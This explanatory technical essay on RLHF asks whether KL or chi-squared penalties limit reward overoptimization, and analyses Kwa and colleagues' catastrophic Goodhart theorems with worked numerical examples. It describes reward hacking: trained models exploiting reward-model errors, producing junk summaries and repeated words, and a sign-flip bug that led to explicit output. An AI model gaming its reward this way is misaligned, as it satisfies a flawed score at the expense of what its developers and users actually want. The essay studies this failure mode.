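# Does a KL penalty protect against reward overoptimization, and does a chi-squared penalty do better?

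## What is the KL penalty meant to protect against?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to move the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. In this last step, they commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from where it started. They usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

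The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward by keeping the model close to its starting point. This hope is justified for only some kinds of error. Some researchers prefer to measure the distance from the starting point with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common. A footnote in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the chi-squared divergence better.

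### From comparisons to a score

Chess has a built-in reward because its rules determine who won. No such rules determine whether a summary or a piece of advice is good, so developers have to construct the reward from human data. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) call this difficulty the missing reward in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, constructed one for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The reward model was a language model with an extra output layer that gives a single number r, and training minimized the average of

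−log σ( r(preferred summary) − r(other summary) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 1 point higher than the other, σ gives a 73% chance that the labeler picks it, and a 2-point difference gives 88%. The formula uses only differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero.

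The score that training optimizes is a proxy reward, U. The true reward, V, is how good a response really is by the standard the designers care about, and the reward error, X, is the difference between the two. In the notation of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), U = V + X. This equation holds by definition, so any conclusion about overoptimization depends on what X is like.

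Part of X comes from the reward model mispredicting the labelers' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model, which was biased toward longer summaries, scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Another part comes from labelers misjudging what the designers wanted. In Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers chose the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones 96% of the time. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the post, and the researchers suspected that labelers were rewarding copying because it is quick to check.

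Reinforcement learning favors responses with a high proxy reward U, which can come from a high true reward V or a high error X. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing a fixed reward model almost always raises the proxy reward, but raises the true reward only for a while.

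Stiennon and colleagues optimized one model far past that point. A person had summarized one post as coming from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized model's summary opens with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with swearing and "pls". Its summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a girlfriend follow almost the same pattern, including the triple question marks. The labelers' comparisons presumably contained nothing like this, so the reward model had no chance to learn that it is bad.

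### The penalized objective and its solution

Call the model before reward training the reference model, π0, and the model under training π. For a given prompt, the density ratio of a response y is w(y) = π(y)/π0(y), the trained model's probability of the response divided by the reference model's. The reverse KL divergence is the average of log w over responses drawn from the trained model:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log w] = Σ π(y) · log( π(y)/π0(y) ).

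The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over π's responses; the forward version averages −log w over the reference model's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every response with the same probability, and it is infinite if π can give a response that π0 never gives. If π always gives one particular response that π0 gives one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

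Training then maximizes, on average over prompts,

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where β is a positive number that sets how much reward one nat must bring in. This problem has an exact solution if one ignores the limits of the network and of the training run. Define

q(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_π0[exp(U/β)],

so that Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives U = β·log(q/π0) + β·log Z. Put this into the objective and the π0 terms cancel:

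E_π[U] − β·E_π[log(π/π0)] = β·log Z − β·E_π[log(π/q)] = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖q).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at π = q. An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains the same derivation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(U/β) in place of the evidence.

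Each response's new probability is its reference probability times exp(U/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One extra point of proxy reward therefore multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

In an invented example with three responses, A is an adequate summary, B is a good one, and C is junk that the reward model badly overrates.

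| | V | X | U | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 70% | 44.7% | 11.9% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29.9% | 51.9% | 37.5% |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Average proxy reward | | | | 1.30 | 1.66 | 3.40 |
| Average true reward | | | | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| KL, in nats | | | | 0 | 0.21 | 3.03 |

At β = 1 the weights are 0.7·e = 1.903, 0.299·e² = 2.209 and 0.001·e⁵ = 0.148. They sum to 4.261, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the probabilities in the column. At β = 0.5 the exponents double, so the weights become 5.17, 16.32 and 22.03, which sum to 43.52. At β = 1, probability shifts mostly from A to B, and the true reward rises. At β = 0.5, C's probability rises from one in a thousand to about half, and the true reward falls below its starting value even though the proxy reward has more than doubled.

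### Penalty, budget and target

A KL budget caps the divergence at a fixed number k, so the problem becomes maximizing E_π[U] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ k. The solution belongs to the same family q, but the budget now determines β. In the example, a budget of 3.03 nats reproduces the β = 0.5 column exactly.

The penalty and the budget behave differently when the reward changes. Suppose the reward model scored C at 8 instead of 5. With β fixed at 0.5, C's share rises from 51% to 99.8% and the divergence rises to 6.9 nats, because the higher score outweighs the penalty for the extra divergence. Under the budget of 3.03 nats, C's share cannot exceed about 54%, however high its score, because any larger share would by itself exceed the budget.

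Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hit a target KL, which works much like a budget once the adjustment has settled. At each update they computed the relative gap (KL − target)/target, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. So β rises by at most 2% per update when the KL is above the target and falls by at most 2% when it is below. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive story continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. For summaries they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

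None of these methods can distinguish a high score that reflects real improvement from one that doesn't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in its experiments that the KL penalty had a similar effect on the true score to stopping training early.

### The argument for staying close

The best argument for the penalty is based on the reward model's training data. In the simplest version of the procedure of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers compared only responses from the reference model. Fitting the reward model to those comparisons should keep its errors small, on average, on responses of that kind. It doesn't similarly limit errors on responses that the reference model rarely gives, and reinforcement learning makes those responses more likely if they score well. The penalty discourages this shift. Kwa and colleagues describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting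 the consequences of reward-model errors in this way.

The penalty can be very large. Suppose a string of junk tokens has a reference probability of e^(−1000) but scores well. A model that always produced it would have a KL divergence of 1,000 nats from the reference model, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 100 points of reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's responses, so the string would have to score about 100 standard deviations above the average to offset the penalty. When they trained a model without a penalty, using a classifier's score for how positive a text is as the reward, it produced similar junk, such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

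The penalty also keeps the text fluent and on topic, and discourages the model from producing only one kind of response. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) discusses it as a way to make training more stable.

Still, the argument for the penalty depends on the reward being roughly right near the reference model, which isn't always true. A bug once reversed the sign of Ziegler and colleagues' reward, while training still kept the model close to natural language. They had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. Staying close to natural language kept the text fluent but did not prevent the explicit content.

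A reward model can be accurate on average over the reference model's responses and still vastly overrate one response in a million. That error barely changes the average, but the factor exp(U/β) can greatly increase the response's probability.

### Heavy and light tails

The harm rare errors can do depends on how quickly values of X become rarer as they get larger among the reference model's responses. The table compares three distributions: a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential with mean 1, and a Pareto for which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (for x of at least 1).

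| Chance of exceeding | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 10⁸⁸ |
| Exponential | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| Pareto | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

At 5 the exponential and the Pareto look alike. At 20 they differ by a factor of about 60,000.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues define this to mean that e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. The Pareto distribution meets this condition because an exponential eventually outgrows any power of x. The exponential distribution doesn't (with rate 1 and t = ½, the product is e^(−x/2), which goes to zero), so it is light-tailed, as is the normal. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its error can't be heavy-tailed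 under this definition. Kwa and colleagues call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

Whether the formula for q defines a distribution depends on how heavy the tail of U is, because the formula divides by Z, the reference model's average of exp(U/β). If U is normal, Z is finite for every β. If U is exponential with mean 1, Z is finite only when β is above 1. If U is Pareto, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula never defines a distribution.

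### Three things a guarantee could bound

A KL penalty could protect against overoptimization in three senses. A KL budget could bound the loss of true reward, E_π0[V] − E_π[V], so that training cannot leave the model much worse than it was. It could bound the inflation of the proxy, E_π[X] − E_π0[X], so that a rise in the score roughly matches the rise in true reward. Or it could bound the shortfall, which is the gap between the trained model's true reward and that of the best achievable policy.

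In the β = 0.5 column of the example, the loss is 0.43 and the inflation is 2.53. The shortfall is 1.13, because a model that always gave B would get a reward of 2. Always giving B would have required a KL divergence of only 1.21 nats, less than half of the trained model's.

A bound on inflation also bounds the loss. The solution q does at least as well as π0 on the penalized objective, so its proxy reward cannot be lower than π0's, and its inflation must be at least as large as any loss of true reward. A bound on the loss does not bound inflation. In what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high while the true reward is no better than the reference model's, so inflation has no limit even though the loss can be zero. Bounding either one does not limit the shortfall. In the example, a model that stays at π0 has no loss or inflation but still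 falls 0.70 short of always giving B.

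## When does a KL budget limit the loss of true reward?

A KL budget limits how far the probabilities of responses can move. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns this into a limit on how far the average of any numerical property of the responses can move, such as their proxy reward, true reward or length. Applying it to true reward shows that, under a fixed budget, the most that average true reward can fall depends on how true reward varies among the reference model's responses, not on the reward model's errors.

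### From nats to averages

Let f(y) be the number attached to response y, let λ be any positive number, and write E0 for an average over the reference model's responses. Take the solution of the penalized objective, with f in place of U and λ in place of 1/β:

q(y) = π0(y) · exp(λ·f(y)) / Z, with Z = E0[exp(λ·f)].

For any trained model π, the divergence from q is

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π0) − λ·E_π[f] + log E0[exp(λ·f)].

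A KL divergence is never negative, so

E_π[f] ≤ ( KL(π‖π0) + log E0[exp(λ·f)] ) / λ.

The right-hand side depends on the trained model only through its KL divergence. The inequality holds for every λ, so the tightest bound comes from the λ that minimizes the right-hand side. A small λ makes the first term large, while a large λ lets rare, high values of f dominate the second. If Z is infinite for every λ, the inequality still holds but gives no finite bound.

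The bound is also attained when π = q, since KL(π‖q) is then zero and the two sides are equal. So no argument from the KL divergence alone could improve on it.

### Two standard cases

A quantity is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E0[exp(λ(f − E0[f]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this with equality. The inequality then becomes

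E_π[f] − E0[f] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The sum is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2·KL). The same argument applied to −f shows that the average can fall by at most this amount too. So a KL of 2 nats can move the average by at most two standard deviations, and a KL of 8 nats by at most four.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives this bound mainly as a ceiling on improvement. If the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, no training algorithm can improve the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL). A later version of the paper, by Mroueh and Nitsure, keeps the same condition. Mroueh also covers somewhat heavier tails, including exponential ones, for which the ceiling is σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c is a scale parameter. With σ = c = 1 and a KL of 8 nats, this ceiling is 12, compared with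 4 in the sub-Gaussian case. Mroueh suggests raising the ceiling by using a reference model with fatter-tailed rewards. This helps if the fat tail is at the top, but a fat tail at the bottom lowers the floor in the same way, so the same KL budget allows a larger loss.

The other standard case is a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a labeler finds the response acceptable. Any such quantity is sub-Gaussian with σ = ½ (Hoeffding's lemma), so its mean can shift by at most √(KL/2). From 2 nats on, this bound is at least 1 and adds no information, because the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't move by more than 1 anyway. Ziegler and colleagues' KL targets were all above 2 nats.

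One can do better by using the reference model's actual failure rate. If the reference model fails with probability p0 and the trained model with probability p, choosing the best λ gives

p·log(p/p0) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p0)) ≤ KL.

The 54% cap on junk in the three-response example comes from this formula. If the reference model fails 1% of the time, a budget of 1 nat lets the failure rate rise to about 36%, and a budget of log 100, about 4.6 nats, lets the model fail every time. For a 10-nat budget to rule out a model that always fails, the reference model has to fail less than once in about 22,000 responses, so a KL budget gives little assurance at the sizes people have used.

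### True reward's own tails

Now let f be −V. The inequality becomes a limit on the loss of true reward:

E0[V] − E_π[V] ≤ ( KL(π‖π0) + log E0[exp(λ(E0[V] − V))] ) / λ.

The error X does not appear in this inequality. If very bad responses become rare at least exponentially fast in the reference model, the right-hand side is finite for some λ, and a KL budget sets a lower bound on true reward. This bound holds for every policy within the budget, regardless of how the policy was produced, so it holds even if the reward model is biased, heavy-tailed, or deliberately designed to do harm.

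If V has a heavy lower tail, no KL budget above zero limits how far its average can fall. Suppose one response in a billion is a disaster that scores −1,000,000, and all others score 0. The reference model's average score is −0.001. A model that gives the disaster once in a thousand responses has an average score of −1,000, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.001·log(10⁶) − 0.001, or about 0.013 nats. A truly heavy lower tail always contains a worse disaster that isn't too much rarer, so the average can fall further within the same budget. Heavy-tailed errors are dangerous for the same reason. A reader asked what happens when true reward and error are both heavy-tailed in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post with an earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' results. The reply was that almost anything can happen, because KL puts practically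 no restriction on the average of a heavy-tailed quantity.

Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues covers the light-tailed case. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model and the KL divergence is bounded, then the quantity's average under the trained model is also bounded, and it returns to the reference value as the KL divergence goes to zero. The first part follows from applying the inequality with any λ for which the exponential average is finite. The second follows from setting λ = √KL. The inequality's first term is then √KL and its second is approximately λ times half the variance, so both go to zero as the KL divergence does.

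Kwa and colleagues prove the theorem differently, by showing that exponential reweighting moves an average by a given amount with the least KL and then appealing to continuity. Their proof doesn't give a numerical bound. They use the theorem mostly to argue that a cap on KL limits gains in true reward, and it has a small gap when applied to losses. Their definition of a heavy tail concerns only large positive values, so a V with a light upper tail and a heavy lower one counts as light-tailed, and for such a V the average can drop without limit even as the KL goes to zero. The theorem is correct if "light-tailed" means light in both directions.

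In practice, developers control the KL divergence averaged over prompts. If the same σ works for every prompt, the sub-Gaussian bound still holds, but it limits only the average loss of true reward. With an average of 8 nats, a model could match the reference on 99% of prompts and diverge from it by 800 nats on each of the rest. True reward on those remaining prompts could fall by σ√1600, or 40σ, while the overall average fell by only 0.4σ.

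The tails of X matter under a KL penalty, though not under a KL budget, because a penalty limits the KL divergence only indirectly. With β fixed, the optimal policy scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model does, so β·KL can't exceed the gain in proxy reward. If U is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_U, that gain is at most σ_U√(2·KL), which implies KL ≤ 2σ_U²/β². True reward can then fall by at most 2·σ_V·σ_U/β. With σ_U = 1 and β = 0.1, this is a weak bound of 20 standard deviations of true reward. If U has a heavy upper tail, the argument fails because nothing caps the KL divergence.

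### A worked case with normal distributions

A floor on true reward falls far short of guaranteeing improvement. Suppose that under the reference model, V and X are independent and normal with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then U = V + X has standard deviation √5, about 2.24. Shifting the mean of V by a and the mean of X by b gives a KL divergence of a²/2 + b²/8 nats, so we can directly compare different policies under a KL budget of 8 nats.

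| Policy, using all 8 nats | Change in V | Change in X | Change in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible U | +1.8 | +7.2 | +8.9 |
| Highest possible V | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| A bad policy with a good score | −2 | +6.9 | +4.9 |
| Lowest possible V | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The first row shows the result of ideal training on the proxy, with β ≈ 0.56. U rises by √5 × 4, and V gets one fifth of that gain because it accounts for one fifth of U's variance. True reward rises, but 6.4 of the 8 nats go into raising the error, and the gain is 2.2 points less than the same budget could have achieved.

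The policy in the third row is more worrying. It scores higher than the policy that is best for true reward, but its true reward is 2 points below the reference model's. It's within the budget, so the KL guarantee doesn't exclude it. Ideal training avoids it in this case because X and V are independent. If their correlation were below −½, even the policy with the highest U would lower V.

Mroueh has a result about this gap between the two rewards. Let q_V be the policy that would be optimal if one could train on V itself with the same β. Then the gain in true reward is at most the gain in proxy reward minus

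β · log E_{q_V}[exp((X − E0[X])/β)].

In the normal case the correction is 2/β, or about 3.6, which gives a ceiling of 5.4 on the true gain, when the actual gain is 1.8. Mroueh then assumes that the correction grows at least in proportion to q_V's KL divergence. A linear term can outgrow a square root, and true reward would then have to fall. Mroueh offers this as an explanation for the declines that researchers have measured. The explanation seems plausible, but it depends mostly on the assumption. Without that assumption, the result is only a ceiling on true reward and does not protect against a loss.

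### Best-of-n sampling

The same bounds apply to best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose no two responses tie, and let u be a response's rank by proxy reward among the reference model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank has density 1 for a single draw and n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws, so the second density is also the density ratio. Averaging its logarithm over the selected responses gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n.

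Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if the reference model always gives the same response, picking the best of a thousand copies changes nothing, so the divergence is zero. Mroueh proves the bound under weaker assumptions that allow different responses to have the same reward.

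The formula grows slowly with n, reaching 8 nats at n ≈ 8,100. The largest of 8,100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so in the worked case best-of-8,100 would raise U by about 8.5 and V by about 1.7. Ideal training with the same divergence would raise them by 8.9 and 1.8, so a better optimizer could add little.

### Does true reward keep rising as the penalty weakens?

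The most encouraging result from Kwa and colleagues is Theorem 4. According to the theorem, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. X and V must also be independent, a condition that appears in the paper's discussion but not in the theorem's statement.

The factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the penalized solution changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if there were no error. If V is standard normal, its new average is 1/β whatever the distribution of X. The errors add to the KL divergence but don't lower the average of V.

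This argument requires the solution to exist for every β, but with exponential tails it doesn't. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses a standard normal V and an independent exponential X with rate 1. For β above 1, V still has average 1/β, and X remains exponential but with average m = β/(β − 1). The KL divergence is 1/(2β²) from V plus m − 1 − log m from X.

| β | Average V | Average X | KL, in nats |
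|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 8.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 96 |
| 1 or less | no optimum | | |

When β is 1 or less, a policy can increase its penalized score, m − β(m − 1 − log m), without limit by raising m and leaving V unchanged. So there is no best policy, and the objective doesn't require V to go up. Setting a KL budget doesn't help either, because every budget corresponds to some β above 1, which keeps true reward below 1 however many nats the budget allows. At 8 nats, true reward is 0.91, whereas it would be 2.8 if the error were normal with the same standard deviation.

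The example meets the theorem's conditions. An exponential distribution is not heavy-tailed by the paper's definition, V is unbounded, U is continuous, and X and V are independent. The problem seems to be in the proof, which fixes β and writes down the reweighted optimum without checking that it exists. The theorem holds if we also require the tails of U to fall faster than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues impose a similar condition on X in Theorem 6, which models optimization as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The extra requirement on U is slightly stronger than necessary, because if V had an exponential tail at least as heavy as X's, true reward would grow without limit as β approached the point where the optimum disappears.

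*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a scale for comparing the tail conditions in the two theorems. It classifies a quantity by the largest θ for which the probability that its size exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some constant K. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and anything below 1 is heavy. Theorem 2 works for a V with θ of 1 or more. Theorem 4, as a general claim about light tails, needs θ above 1, so it leaves out exponential errors even though they are not heavy-tailed.

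A real language model has a finite number of possible responses, so X has a maximum and an optimum always exists. But raising true reward can still take a large KL divergence. With the exponential error cut off at 50, true reward does pass 1 as β drops below 1, but reaching an average of 2 takes a KL divergence of about 50 nats, compared with 2 nats when training on the true reward.

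## What happens when the errors are heavy-tailed?

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is almost zero. So neither a KL budget nor a KL penalty, however large its coefficient β, limits how far the policy can inflate the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove this for distributions of scores and for language models.

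### How almost no KL buys a huge average

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is less than ε.

The construction has one move. Let p(t) be the reference model's chance of a score above t, and pick a number c. Scale up the probability of every score above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. This changes the mean by

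( c/t − p(t) ) × ( average score above t − average score below t ).

If we shift the scores so that the reference mean is zero, the average above t exceeds t and the average below t is negative, so the second bracket is larger than t. The mean therefore rises by more than c − t·p(t). If the distribution has a finite mean, t·p(t) goes to zero as t grows, so for large t the rise is at least about c.

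The KL divergence is easy to write down because the density ratio takes only two values:

KL = (c/t)·log( (c/t)/p(t) ) + (1 − c/t)·log( (1 − c/t)/(1 − p(t)) ).

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is less than (c/t)·log(1/p(t)). By definition, a heavy tail eventually exceeds e^(−a·t) for every a > 0, so log(1/p(t)) is eventually less than a·t and the first term is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the first term also goes to zero, and so does the total.

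For example, if the reference model's scores follow a Pareto distribution and exceed t with probability p(t) = 1/t³, their mean is 1.5. The new distribution exceeds t with probability c/t, where c = 10 in this example. At t = 1,000, the reference model exceeds the threshold once in a billion responses, and the new distribution does so 1% of the time. Scores above 1,000 average 1,500, so the new mean is 0.01 × 1,500 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 16.5. The KL divergence is 0.01·log(10⁷) + 0.99·log(0.99), or about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the mean is still about 16.5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

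For light tails, the same trick doesn't take less KL divergence as t grows. With an exponential score, log(1/p(t)) is t, so raising the mean by 10 takes a KL divergence of 9.9 nats at t = 1,000 and 10 nats at t = 1,000,000. With a normal score, log(1/p(t)) is roughly t²/2, and the KL divergence at those two values of t is about 5,000 nats and 5 million nats.

The mean can also grow while the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail also falls as 1/t³. They raise the probability of exceeding t to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. In the Pareto example, the same change with t = 10¹⁵ would give a mean of about 1,500 and a KL divergence of less than a ten-billionth of a nat.

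The effect is strong for power laws, but it also occurs with milder heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues give an example with Weibull distributions, for which the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1. Their selector picks the largest of n values with probability proportional to 1/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the average selected value goes to infinity, while the information the choice carries about the values, measured with KL, stays bounded.

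A policy can do this by returning the best of n samples with probability 1/log n and an ordinary sample otherwise. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n and KL is convex, so this mixture stays within 1 nat for every n. With θ = ½, the average score grows slowly but without limit as n increases. It rises by about 8 for n = 1,000, 15 for n = 1 million and 29 for n = 1 trillion.

### From scores to language models

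Theorem 1 is about scores, but training changes a model's probabilities for each next token. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the result to this setting. They treat a response as written one token at a time, with a reward that depends only on the finished text. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

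The proof applies the same scaling to whole responses. It multiplies the probabilities of all responses that score above t by one factor greater than 1, and those of all other responses by one factor less than 1. Responses with the same score keep the same relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two response distributions equals the KL divergence between the two score distributions. Any distribution over complete texts can also be written as a token-by-token policy, in which each next token has its conditional probability given the text so far. So a language model could in principle represent the policy exactly.

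Neither theorem requires true reward and error to be related in any particular way, and Corollary 1 adds only the requirement that true reward be light-tailed. As the KL divergence goes to zero, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference model's.

The average true reward can move at most σ√(2·KL) from its reference average. The next table applies this bound to the Pareto example with c = 10 and a true reward V that is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. The last column gives a tighter bound for the constructed policy alone. That policy changes only a share c/t of responses, and the average V among responses with total probability p(t) under the reference policy is at most √(2·log(1/p(t))) from the reference average. The tighter bound is the product, (c/t)·√(2·log(1/p(t))).

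| t | New share above t | Average proxy reward | KL, in nats | Most V can move, any policy with this KL | Most V can move, this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 0.024 | 0.0001 |

In the bottom row, the proxy reward is eleven times its starting value, but the true reward has barely changed. This holds even if the high-scoring responses are as bad as the tail of V allows, because the policy gives them so rarely.

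### A penalized objective with no best policy

When U has a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite, so the usual formula for the optimal policy fails at every β. By Theorem 3, for any M there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below 1. Its penalized score is more than M − β, so the objective has no upper bound and no policy is optimal.

Making β larger doesn't help. With β = 100, a thousand times the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the Pareto example with c = 1,000 and t = 10⁹ still has an average proxy reward of about 1,501. The KL divergence is 0.00005 nats, so the penalty is only 0.005 points. Kwa and colleagues add that the same weakness remains if the KL divergence compares the situations an agent visits instead of the actions it takes, as other researchers have proposed.

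When an objective has no upper bound, very different policies can all score arbitrarily well, so the objective doesn't determine what happens to V. Kwa and colleagues give a variant that does. Suppose training maximizes g(E[U]) minus the KL penalty, where g is a squashing function that never exceeds 1. The penalized score can get arbitrarily close to 1, but only with a very high average proxy reward and a KL divergence near zero. A policy within δ of this limit has a KL divergence of at most δ/β, so V differs from its reference value by at most σ√(2δ/β). As optimization improves, δ shrinks and true reward returns to its reference value.

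The function g applies to the average. Squashing each response's score separately would remove the heavy tail, so the theorem would no longer apply. The paper lists a bounded or light-tailed reward as a way to prevent the problem, but when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, clipping it introduces its own error.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Catastrophic Goodhart means only that optimization achieves nothing in the end, although the word "catastrophic" suggests disaster. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* introduced the term in May 2023. A commenter on the post objected that being no better off than before training "isn't very bad", and that a company might read the result as proof that the worst case is harmless.

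One co-author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on a new task loses its ability to do an old one. The post was also meant to show that proxies can fail even when error is independent of true reward, and under that assumption the outcome can't be worse than no optimization. The co-author also argued that returning to the starting point can be a serious failure, because if a developer relies on RLHF to make a model safe, a model with no more true reward than the reference model is no safer.

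That reply seems right about the stakes, but the commenter's complaint about the word is fair. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use clearer terms in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimizing a measure is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. Corollary 1 describes the weak kind.

### Selecting for high scores

The 2023 post modelled optimization as sampling responses and keeping only those with a proxy reward above a threshold. It didn't involve KL, and it assumed that X and V are independent. Its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the proofs. In May 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* replaced the threshold with a KL penalty and dropped the independence assumption, which it describes as probably the weakest part of the earlier work. Kwa and colleagues then turned the posts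 into a paper, with a version for the ICML conference, and presented the final version at NeurIPS in December 2024. The final version includes the threshold results as Theorems 5 and 6.

Theorem 5 has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent draws of X exceeds a high value about twice as often as a single draw does. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
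- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Precisely, t^k·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some k > 1.

Then the average of V among responses with U ≥ t returns to V's ordinary average as t goes to infinity.

This happens because, with heavy tails, a high sum is more likely to come from one extreme value than from two moderately high ones. Suppose X and V both have densities proportional to e^(−√x) for positive x, and their sum is 100. The density at 100 and 0 is proportional to e^(−10), while at 50 and 50 it is proportional to e^(−14.1), which is about 60 times smaller. With standard normal densities, an even split is more likely. For a sum of 10, it gives e^(−25), while 10 and 0 gives e^(−50), so high-scoring responses tend to have some of both X and V. When the tails are heavy and X has the heavier one, a high sum comes almost entirely from X.

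The selection also barely favors good responses over bad ones. With a Pareto error and a threshold of 100, a response with V = 2 needs an error above 98 to pass, and one with V = 0 needs an error above 100. The better response is only 6% more likely to pass.

Theorem 6 covers errors with sufficiently light tails. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average of V among the selected responses grows without limit. Normal errors meet the condition on the ratio, but exponential errors don't because their ratio is always 1/e.

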